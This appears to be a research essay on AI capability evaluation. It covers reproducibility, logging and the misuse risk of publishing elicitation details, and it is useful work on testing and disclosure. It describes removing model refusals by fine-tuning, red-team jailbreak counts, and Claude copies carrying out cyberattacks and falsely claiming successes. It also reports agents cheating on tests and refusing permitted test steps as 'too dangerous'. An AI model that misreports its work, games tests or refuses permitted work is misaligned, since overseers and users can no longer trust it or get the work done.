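In its 2026 practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets that share no items:

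- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which evaluators read closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, on which they compare prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they leave unseen until they have finished tuning and then use for the reported score.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning set can be a smaller share of a very large test. Small tests are harder to split. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, so the same split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, and each one would change that score by 8 to 12.5 percentage points. An evaluator can avoid this by tuning on other tasks, as METR's guidelines suggest, but those tasks then need to resemble the test.

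To check for this kind of inflation, a reader needs to know how the evaluators divided the questions and how many setups they tried. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change, including the settings they discarded, along with the reason for it and its effect on the score. A score from the third prompt the evaluators tried deserves more trust than the same score from the three-hundredth, unless they measured it on questions they hadn't used to choose the prompt.

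### What a second team needs

To repeat a test, another team needs the actual materials. The International Network asks evaluators to keep the model version, the provider that served it, the prompt templates, the scoring setup and all settings that affect the model's output. It also asks for the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation software. Under STREAM, naming an open-source scaffold is enough, but a second team also needs to know its version because a later release may have different tools or instructions.

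NIST, the US standards agency, has been preparing similar guidance. In January 2026 it announced a first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early October 2026, and the practices are voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to document their settings and to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

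Even prompts and scoring rules can be hard to find in published documents. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard summary that lists the metric and prompting method beside each score. To try it out, they searched the public documentation of three models. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish more than most, they often had to consult other papers and websites to find which metric a score used. They could not determine the metric or prompting method for any of the 13 scores they collected for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0.

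An EvalCard would help most with simple question-and-answer tests. The preliminary format has no column for the scaffold, the tools or the token budget, so two agents that differ greatly in these could have identical entries. Dhar and colleagues mention computing cost as a possible addition, and they have not yet tested whether readers find the format useful.

Written descriptions also omit details that the evaluators don't know about. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come from the test, the scaffold and sometimes the model's provider. These instructions can conflict, and it may be difficult to reconstruct what the agent saw. A full log records the instructions the agent received, what it wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. They recommend that the log also include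 the grader's instructions and decisions. When another model does the grading, it may mark the same answer differently on different occasions.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a joint guide from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several other organisations, show what logs can reveal. In their example, they ran agents on all 40 Cybench challenges ten times. They list the conditions a reader would need to understand the logs:

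- The agents could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and submit as many answers as they liked.
- They worked in a simple scaffold that let them run commands and Python code, on a version of Linux with security tools.
- Their instructions described the work as cybersecurity tasks but did not explicitly call it a test.

Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway through a challenge. They then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found only a few of the refusals because the models refused in many different ways. They concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results, but they could not tell from the search by how much. A second team that ran the same code without reading the transcripts could have reproduced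 the low scores and taken them as confirmation that the models lacked the skill.

Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published evaluations where logs revealed other faults that final scores don't show. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5. Adding tools that a scaffold lacked often improved performance by more than 10%. Other errors inflated scores, as when agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs or copied a bug fix from the recorded history of the program they were supposed to repair.

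In one study of an airline customer-service test, task errors and ambiguities caused pass^5 to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. Some faults are even harder to guess from a description. Researchers noticed only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained the folder name "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was in a test.

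### Why a replication may still fail

Another team can't reproduce a result without access to the model, however complete the report is. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow others to repeat every result, because developers test private versions of their models and use private scaffolds and questions. These private versions include the low-refusal models that some companies keep for assessment. Developers also retire older models, and outsiders can then run them only if the developer has published the weights.

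Evaluators sometimes change the test itself. For its o3 model, OpenAI modified ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory protocols, replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. The change is reasonable, but someone who downloaded the original would be running a different test under the same name.

The same model can also behave differently on different servers. The International Network warns that providers may offer a shorter context length, which limits how much text the model can consider, or use quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and cost. Faulty software can also degrade a model. The effect may not show in an average score, so the Network advises evaluators to run a few questions first and compare the results with published ones.

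Time limits also make results harder to reproduce, since an agent can do less in 45 seconds on a slow server than on a fast one. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which small gains in efficiency greatly improved accuracy because they let the agent finish before a timeout. A token limit is easier to reproduce because it doesn't depend on server speed.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary by chance even when everything else matches. This can happen at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most probable word. One reason is that providers process requests from several customers together, which can cause small rounding differences that change which word ranks highest. In a long agent run, one different word early on may lead to a different plan.

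A second team should therefore expect a similar but not identical score. If it repeats a test with the same setup and number of runs, its average has only about an 83% chance of falling inside the first team's 95% confidence interval, because both averages contain random error. Princeton University researchers recommend running every task several times for this reason, and they used five runs in their study of 14 models. They also want evaluators to report how much each task's result varied between runs. An agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails different tasks each time, and two teams with one run each can distinguish these agents only if both publish results for each task.

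Published attempts to repeat a dangerous-capability result from a report alone seem to be rare. Glazunov and Brand's work on Meta's buffer overflow tests is a near example. Using Meta's original prompt, they got a score for GPT-4 Turbo close to Meta's, so they replicated that one result. If they had published only the much higher score from their Naptime scaffold, without describing the scaffold, readers might have concluded that Meta had made a mistake, when the two teams had measured the model under different conditions.

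Reuel and colleagues have broader but less direct evidence. Their database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 181 groups of results, several organisations reported the same measurement of the same model, and in 94 of these groups the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold is the same for tests of every size. In the extreme case of a 100-question test on which the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs with the same setup would differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time.

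The settings that could explain the differences are mostly missing. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric in the database, 96.5% lacked at least one of the details Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for repeating a test, and every result for an agent lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. For 180 pairs of model and test reported by both developers and independent evaluators, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average. The true gaps may be somewhat smaller, because the database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and could miss a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix.

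## How published details could help someone misuse a model

Evaluators leave some details out of their reports by oversight and others deliberately, to avoid helping someone misuse the model. A published detail leads to harm only if every step in a chain holds:

1. An evaluator publishes the detail.
2. Someone with harmful aims finds it and understands it.
3. They can apply it to a model they have access to.
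4. This gives them an ability they would otherwise lack.
5. They use the ability to cause harm.

Some of the harm might have happened anyway, because the person could have learned the same thing elsewhere or succeeded without it. The added risk of publishing is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

added risk = P(harm if the evaluator publishes) − P(harm if the evaluator does not publish)

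For one would-be attacker, let *r* be the chance of obtaining the detail if the evaluator publishes it, and *q* the chance of obtaining it, or something equally good, if the evaluator does not. Let *a* be the chance that the attacker can apply it to a model they have access to, and *g* how much applying it raises their chance of causing harm. Ignoring any help that publication gives defenders, the added risk is (*r* − *q*) × *a* × *g*. The invented figures below illustrate why people of moderate skill may gain the most.

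| Would-be attacker | *r* | *q* | *a* | *g* | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Competent programmer | 60% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Expert team | 95% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 0.5% |

The novice usually can't apply the detail, and the expert team would probably have worked it out alone. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the range between them a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The range depends on what the evaluator publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication without practical code often prompts others to make its findings easier to apply. If someone turned the detail into a tool that half of novices could run, the novice's added risk would rise to 1.25%. There are far more novices than expert teams, but an expert team may do much more damage if it succeeds.

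Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what publication decision they would like the whole field to make. They reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that a paper adds no risk because another group will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise every group could publish on the grounds that the others will. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already public. Their position here is harder to accept, since no change of policy can withdraw existing publications, but it guards against a field releasing a dangerous method in small steps that each look harmless.

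### Where the chain is weak

A report that a model solved more tasks with a larger token budget gives someone who wants to misuse the model almost nothing to copy. The main barrier to using a larger budget is cost, which some attackers avoid paying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from other customers.

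Outsiders often can't apply a published fine-tuning method to the model that the developer tested, because they usually lack its weights. They may be able to use the method on a model with public weights, but that model may be weaker. Scaffolds that evaluators built around a low-refusal version may also be less useful to outsiders, because the public version may refuse the same requests.

Restricting access to the strongest models can also limit the use of scaffolds written for them. The cases of malicious cyber activity that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Claude Fable or Mythos. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get into a pre-release Claude model, and all failed. But a scaffold that works only with a restricted model becomes useful to such a group once a comparable model is widely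 available.

Repeated attempts often fail at the fourth step, because the attacker has to recognise the right answer. At the fifth step, the attacker may need equipment, materials or practical skill that no scaffold supplies. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group already had relevant expertise and hardware, yet its field test of a rocket appears to have failed. Publishing a scaffold like this one may also matter little, since engineering teams ordinarily divide work between a writer and a reviewer.

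### Comparing the kinds of detail

The kinds of detail differ in how widely they apply and in what a person needs to use them. The table gives the typical case for each.

| Kind of detail | Does it transfer to other models? | Does it need the weights? | Are equivalents already public? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principle, such as tool use | Yes, to most capable models | No | Almost always | No |
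| Prompts | Partly; wording tuned to one model may not suit another | No | Usually for general advice, less often for expert instructions | No, but a developer can change a hosted model's response to them |
| Scaffold code | Often, after small changes, but the gain varies | No | Yes for hacking; less likely for specialised work | No |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Often, to similar models | Yes, or a suitable fine-tuning service | Usually for general methods | No |
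| Fine-tuning data | Yes, to many models | No, if the data also work as examples in a prompt | Depends on the data | No |

Publishing a general principle adds the least risk, because *q* is close to *r*. Developers advertise tool use as a product feature, so an attacker learns nothing from reading that the tested model had a command line. Prompts are easy to copy, but how much they help an attacker depends on their content. Telling the model to plan before it acts is common advice, while a page of instructions from a virologist could contain knowledge that a novice lacks.

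Scaffold code mainly saves labour. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between a scientific insight, which helps highly capable people who could not quite have reached it themselves, and code, which helps less capable people who could not have written it from the paper. An evaluator's scaffold is often like the code in this distinction, because a skilled programmer could build something similar from a description. Withholding the code but publishing the full design would therefore mostly slow down less skilled people.

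A fine-tuning recipe includes details such as the training method, the settings and the amount of data. It helps people who can already run a training job, though they may still need the data. The data can be more valuable than the recipe because they may represent months of expert work and are useful for training many different models. Describing the data reveals less than publishing them. A reader who learns that the testers used expert laboratory protocols has an idea of how to improve a model but would still have to obtain the protocols.

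People can also use such data without training a model on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code that anyone could download from the code-sharing site GitHub. As the model works, the plug-in gives it a condensed collection of more than 85,000 software flaws that a Chinese reporting platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. Google considers the plug-in a way to make a model approach code more like an expert, but does not report how much this published enhancement helped the attackers.

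Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards may not make the model more skilled, but they can give the public access to skills the model already has. ISED warns that publishing everything about such tests would amount to giving people a step-by-step playbook for the tested models. A developer can reduce this risk by fixing the weakness in a model it hosts, but it can't do the same for a model whose weights are public. It also can't stop people from running a downloaded scaffold with a different company's model.

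The risk may also grow after publication, because nobody can take back code or data that others have downloaded. A scaffold that failed to get a dangerous result from the tested model might succeed with a better model a year later.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Fine-tuning data about pathogens could be a data hazard. When a general idea is enough to create the risk, it is an idea hazard. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and proof that a bomb is possible makes others more likely to try. A report that a model failed at a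 dangerous task alone but succeeded with web search could also be an idea hazard, even without the prompts or code.

An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best one, so a discussion that singles out a few shortens the search. In his biosecurity example, defenders who concentrate on viral attacks may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

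The Frontier Model Forum applies this reasoning to tests of biological abilities. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the misuse concern behind restricting details of enhancements is that they may draw attention to potentially dangerous capabilities, not that someone will copy the scaffold. For fine-tuning data, the Forum cites misuse and commercial secrecy as well as the risk of drawing attention.

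The argument about attention seems stronger for the result than for the enhancement. If a report says that a model can help with a dangerous task, that finding draws attention whether or not the report describes the scaffold, and the Forum recommends publishing most high-level findings. Details of the enhancement add to the attention mainly when they show that the ability is easy to obtain. For instance, they might show that the testers only turned on web search, when a reader might have assumed that the result required a specialist team.

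The two hazards call for different precautions. Removing the code from a report makes the method harder to copy, but the report still draws attention to the dangerous task if it names it. Describing the task only in general terms draws less attention, but may leave readers unsure what the test measured. Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An evaluator who conspicuously blacks out one method in an otherwise open report could draw attention to that method in the same way.

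Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His categories help an evaluator identify a risk, but they give no reason to assume it is large.

### When publication helps defenders

Publication can also lower the probability of harm, because defenders read reports too. Shevlane and Dafoe examine when this is likely by comparing AI research with software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let hackers into a program. Security researchers commonly publish these flaws after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix.

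This usually works because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically over the internet. Hackers may also have already found the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so publication helps them less than it might seem to.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the master-key system in each building. A centrifuge design would have helped a country make a nuclear weapon in the 1960s but would not have helped a neighbour build a better bunker. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make one would help an attacker more than a defender.

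Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI misuses to be closer to these examples than to software flaws, because AI often interferes with social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Automatic detection only partly helps, because attackers who get hold of a detector can adapt to it, and screening every call would be costly and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, so other benefits of publishing could still outweigh the harm.

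Their main example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, and they did not consider reports on capability evaluations. Their framework leads to different conclusions for hacking and biology. A company can run a published hacking scaffold on its own software and fix the flaws it finds, so publishing a scaffold is fairly similar to disclosing a software vulnerability. But the company may have little time to fix them. Citrix, a maker of networking products, announced several flaws on 26 August 2025. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that by 5 September, people on criminal forums were discussing how to exploit them with an AI tool designed for security testing.

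In biology, the defender who can act fastest is usually the model's developer, by strengthening safeguards, and a developer that ran the test already knows how testers prompted the model. Knowing this does not give a health agency a vaccine, but publishing it could help other developers and governments look for the same ability in other models. How much it helps them, or attackers, depends on whether they would have found the method themselves.

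### What attackers have used

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its scaffold divided each operation into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also claimed successes it had not had and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

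GTG-1002 built this scaffold itself. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with standard open-source security programs and an open standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic says the group's custom work went into "integration rather than novel capabilities". An evaluator who kept a hacking scaffold secret would probably not have stopped this group, because it needed only general-purpose parts that were already available.

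Attackers less established than state-sponsored groups have also built their own systems. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group that targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents searching for software flaws around the clock. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as university students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

Two other attackers in the same report relied on hacking agents that other people had published, such as PentAGI. Anthropic says these agents reproduce much of the same scaffolding for anyone who downloads them. One attacker was the hacker with the stolen API keys, apparently a single French speaker, who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. The other was a financially motivated group that broke into an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

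Another example is HexStrike AI, a tool made for authorised security testing that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security programs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it can also retry failed attempts automatically, which is a form of the repeated attempts that evaluators use. The first evidence of misuse came from the criminal forum discussions that ThaiCERT described, but these discussions do not establish that anyone succeeded. Google's report provides stronger evidence, describing a suspected China-linked attacker who used HexStrike and a second public agent, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google does not say whether the attacks succeeded.

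Download figures are much weaker evidence of misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* reports that Villager, a security-testing agent that uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached nearly 11,000 downloads within two months of its release. Some of the people who downloaded it may have had criminal aims, but researchers and defenders also download such tools. The figure does show how quickly a released tool can spread too widely to be recalled.

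These cases show that attackers do adopt published scaffolds. They don't show how much harm the scaffolds added, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without them. PentAGI and HexStrike are also tools that people can install and run, whereas a model report usually does no more than describe a scaffold. The investigators trace the tools in these cases to open-source projects or to the attackers' own work, not to an evaluation report. An attacker could still have taken an idea from one. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but it may have no record of what they read beforehand.

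Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because the total risk also includes people with less skill and computing power. Their objection applies to scaffolds, which some people argue evaluators can safely publish because dangerous attackers can build their own. The GTG-1002 case supports this argument for well-resourced groups.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each a risk score based on the attacker, the help the model gave and the possible damage. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 had the highest possible score, although it used a similar number of attack techniques to dozens of medium-risk attackers.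 It differed in how its scaffold linked the techniques together. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to become the main difference between high-risk and other attackers.

If that is right, a good public scaffold could give a less skilled attacker what they lack. Only 54 of the 832 accounts had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, so most had not used it for the later stages of an attack. The figures are limited because they come from one company's customers, Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the score measures how concerning the activity was rather than whether an attack succeeded.

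Publishing scaffold code may also add less risk as models become able to write scaffolds reliably for less skilled attackers. The French-speaking hacker had public agents but also used Claude to build custom tools, including a search engine for stolen personal data. This reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning data that contain expert knowledge the model lacks, and it applies less well to biology, where a novice can't easily check the model's work.

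## Effort estimates and high-level descriptions in place of full disclosure

An evaluator who thinks a scaffold or a set of fine-tuning data is too dangerous to publish can still tell readers something about it. In a footnote to its 2025 brief on reporting biological evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that it might be safe to publish an estimate of effort, such as the hours testers spent enhancing the model, and a general principle, such as tool use. Further detail would go only to trusted experts or stay private.

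The footnote is a compromise. Many experts wanted evaluators to describe their enhancements publicly, but the Forum did not find enough agreement to recommend it. The footnote is a suggestion, since the Forum's summary table still lists even "high-level model enhancements" among the items to share only with trusted networks.

### What an effort figure tells a reader

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers worked hard to raise the score. For example, METR disclosed how little time it had spent on prompts for the raw version of GPT-4, so readers could give less weight to the 26-point gap between that version and the trained one.

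Sample text by McCaslin and colleagues for a fictional model shows what an effort figure could look like. In one example, an internal red team (staff who attack their own company's model to find its weaknesses) spends 240 person-hours over six weeks trying to get past the safeguards, equivalent to one person working full time. The team produces 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around content filters and 3 ways to retrieve unlearned knowledge. These 89 techniques took about 2.7 hours each on average, which suggests that the team mostly adapted known ones, an inference readers could not make from the hours alone.

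In another example, which concerns elicitation more broadly, six full-time researchers work for eight weeks, or about 1,920 hours, with 120 more hours from outside red-team specialists and 40 from subject experts. This total covers all of the developer's in-house tests, so the effort spent on each could be much smaller. If there were ten tests, each would have received about 200 hours on average.

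Readers can also compare the effort with what the people in the threat model could afford. The hypothetical novices in McCaslin and colleagues' example have about $15,000, which would buy 75 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour, the base rate in another of their examples. At the same rate, the six researchers' time would cost $384,000. A large effort figure therefore makes a failure to draw out a dangerous ability more reassuring, because the novices would probably fail too, and makes a success less alarming, because they could not afford to repeat the search. This comparison does not hold if someone publishes an equivalent scaffold, because the novices can then download it and skip the search.

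An effort estimate can itself be sensitive if it is low. If testers found a dangerous ability in one afternoon, publishing that would reveal that the ability is easy to obtain. The Forum allows for such cases, noting that the right audience for information about enhancements may depend on the results.

### Why equal hours can hide unequal searches

Suppose two teams each spend 160 hours enhancing a different model. Every 40 hours, each team measures its model's score on questions it has not used for tuning.

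| Hours spent | Team A's score | Team B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 80 | 52% | 45% |
| 120 | 55% | 52% |
| 160 | 56% | 60% |

Both teams could truthfully report 160 hours of work. Suppose also that the developers treat a score of 65% as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Both models score below it, but the scores support different conclusions.

Team A gained 12 points, then 3, then 1. If each further round added a third as much as the one before, all future rounds together would add only half a point (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2). Team B gained 5 points, then 7, then 8, and one more round like the last would take its model to 68%, so its developer cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability. If both teams had stopped after 120 hours, Team B's model would have looked less capable than Team A's.

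Even a curve like Team A's can be unreliable. On a test of 100 questions run once, chance typically shifts a score near 50% by about 5 points, so a gain of 1 point and a gain of 8 may not differ. The teams would need more questions or repeated runs to tell whether they do. Checking held-out scores as they worked could also spoil the held-out questions, so the teams could instead save a copy of their setup every 40 hours and run all four copies on those questions at the end.

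A curve can also flatten because a team has run out of ideas. For some models in *The Elicitation Game*, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden programming ability, so a team that tried only prompts would have seen its gains shrink to zero.

### What to report alongside the hours

A reader who knows only how many hours a search took can't judge what it might have missed, because that depends first on who did the work. An engineer who has built hacking agents before may get further in a day than a general software tester does in a month. The evaluator can report this without naming anyone, for instance by giving the team's professional background and experience with the model.

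The computing budget limits how many ideas a team can test. AISI paid about $10 for each long attempt at its hacking tasks. At that price, measuring one setup on 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $10,000. A team with $5,000 could not test one idea that thoroughly, however many hours it had. If evaluators start giving AI agents elicitation work, human hours will become less informative and the computing budget will matter more.

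Some 2026 reports give costs, but mainly for running a finished setup. The mathematics pipeline in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* cost roughly $1,000 to run, and GPT-6 Astra's best runs in ARC Prize's two harnesses cost $19,000 and $26,000. These figures leave out the work of finding the setup. A higher cost also does not mean better elicitation, since the cheaper of ARC Prize's two runs had the higher score.

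Readers also need the number of approaches, because 160 hours on one scaffold is a narrower search than 160 hours divided among prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The gain from the last round then shows whether the score was still rising when the team stopped. An evaluator can fit all of this into two sentences, as in this invented example:

> Three engineers who had built hacking agents before spent 160 hours and $60,000 of compute on five approaches, including fine-tuning. The last 40 hours raised the held-out score by 1 point.

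This reveals no prompts, code or data, but it gives the reader far more information than "160 hours". However, outsiders have to take it on trust. Teams may also count hours differently. One may include days spent repairing a broken test environment, while another counts only the time spent trying to raise the score.

### When a high-level description is informative

The Forum gives "tool use" as an example of a general principle, but the term covers setups that produce very different scores. It describes both a model with a calculator and a model in Naptime with a debugger. "We used a scaffold" likewise describes both of ARC Prize's harnesses. Readers can learn from such a broad description what sort of thing the testers did, but not whether they did it well or whether a misuser could do the same.

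Fine-tuning raises the same problem. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk if they don't test versions of a model specially trained for dangerous tasks. According to McCaslin and colleagues, he also points out that "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than a description of the type of data and method used.

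The table ranks some invented descriptions of the same biology test, from least to most informative.

| Description | What the reader learns | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| "We used custom fine-tuning." | The testers changed the weights | Nothing |
| "We fine-tuned the model to stop it refusing." | The testers removed a barrier but did not try to add skill | Almost nothing, since the idea is well known |
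| "We trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser." | The testers tried to add skill, and the score assumes web access | A general direction |
| "We used reinforcement learning on expert troubleshooting questions and on protocols with planted errors, with a web browser." | Which skills the testers trained, and whether these match the threat model | An idea for building a dataset |
| The same, with the number of examples, the computing cost and the scores before and after | How serious the attempt was and what it achieved | A rough budget and an idea of the likely gain |
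| The data, code and settings | Enough to repeat the training, given the weights | Enough to copy it, given the weights |

In the fourth description, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding good answers. The fifth description is much more helpful to readers than the first, but it gives a misuser little extra help, because they would still have to collect the data and run the training. The risk rises most sharply in the last row. An evaluator can therefore usually say much more about a fine-tuned model than "custom fine-tuning" without revealing the method.

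This reasoning fails when knowing the idea is enough to copy the enhancement. Anyone who reads that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by keeping its reasoning between turns and summarising long conversations knows how to do the same. This is also true of the slightly more academic prompt in McCaslin and colleagues' invented results. A high-level description protects an enhancement that takes labour or scarce material to copy, but it fully reveals one that depends on a single simple trick.

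A description of testing can also mislead if the tests were run on a different model from the one the report covers. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had run its specialised fine-tuning tests for misuse only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. A reader who knew only that the report mentioned fine-tuning could have assumed that OpenAI had fine-tuned o3-mini.

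### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI gave a much fuller account in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, the company estimated how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

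They imagined an attacker with technical expertise who could collect specialist data and spend, for example, a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They asked whether such an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They used reinforcement learning again to train it separately for biology and for hacking. The table shows how much of this work they describe in the main text of their paper.

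| Subject | What they disclose | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Biology data | The names of the public datasets, short descriptions of OpenAI's internal ones, and how the team made a synthetic one | The internal data and the amounts used |
| Hacking data | 264 challenges, with their subjects, difficulty levels and source competitions | Details of the successful solutions by another OpenAI model that the team also tried as training data |
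| Training | Reinforcement learning at the highest reasoning setting, using OpenAI's internal methods | The training code and exact settings |
| Tools | A web browser for biology; a command line with security software, and a browser, for hacking | Full details of the scaffold |
| Effort | The imagined attacker's budget | The team's own hours and spending |
| Fine-tuned models | Test scores, with confidence intervals | The weights |

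The description of the synthetic dataset is short but informative. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The team therefore took protocols from the internet, had OpenAI's o3 model insert mistakes, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The description makes clear that the team identified a weakness and trained the model to address it. A reader could not tell this from the phrase "biology fine-tuning" alone.

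Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the harm their paper might do by instructing attackers, because it gave only high-level details. This seems reasonable for the removal of refusals, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models. The description of the domain training gives attackers more ideas, but they would still need specialist data, suitable software and substantial computing power.

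### What the gpt-oss results support

Fine-tuning helped substantially in biology. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned model fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing.

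Fine-tuning improved the model only slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, and the gain was within the margin of error. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions, having the model choose among several possible next steps, and allowing repeated attempts. They report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. They estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

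These small gains from several methods are better evidence than an hours figure would be, but they all came from simple scaffolds. Many of the failures were general, such as managing time badly, making formatting errors when calling tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. A better scaffold might have fixed some of these, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have improved hacking agents by dividing the work among several agents. Because the paper describes the scaffolds and the failures, readers can see that its case is weaker for an attacker who builds a good scaffold than for one who only fine-tunes.

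In biology, the main doubt concerns Wallace and colleagues' data, which they describe as fairly small and incomplete. They suggest that an attacker might gain more by training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, but offer some evidence that this would not be easy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much biology-related data as o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once the team had removed their refusals.

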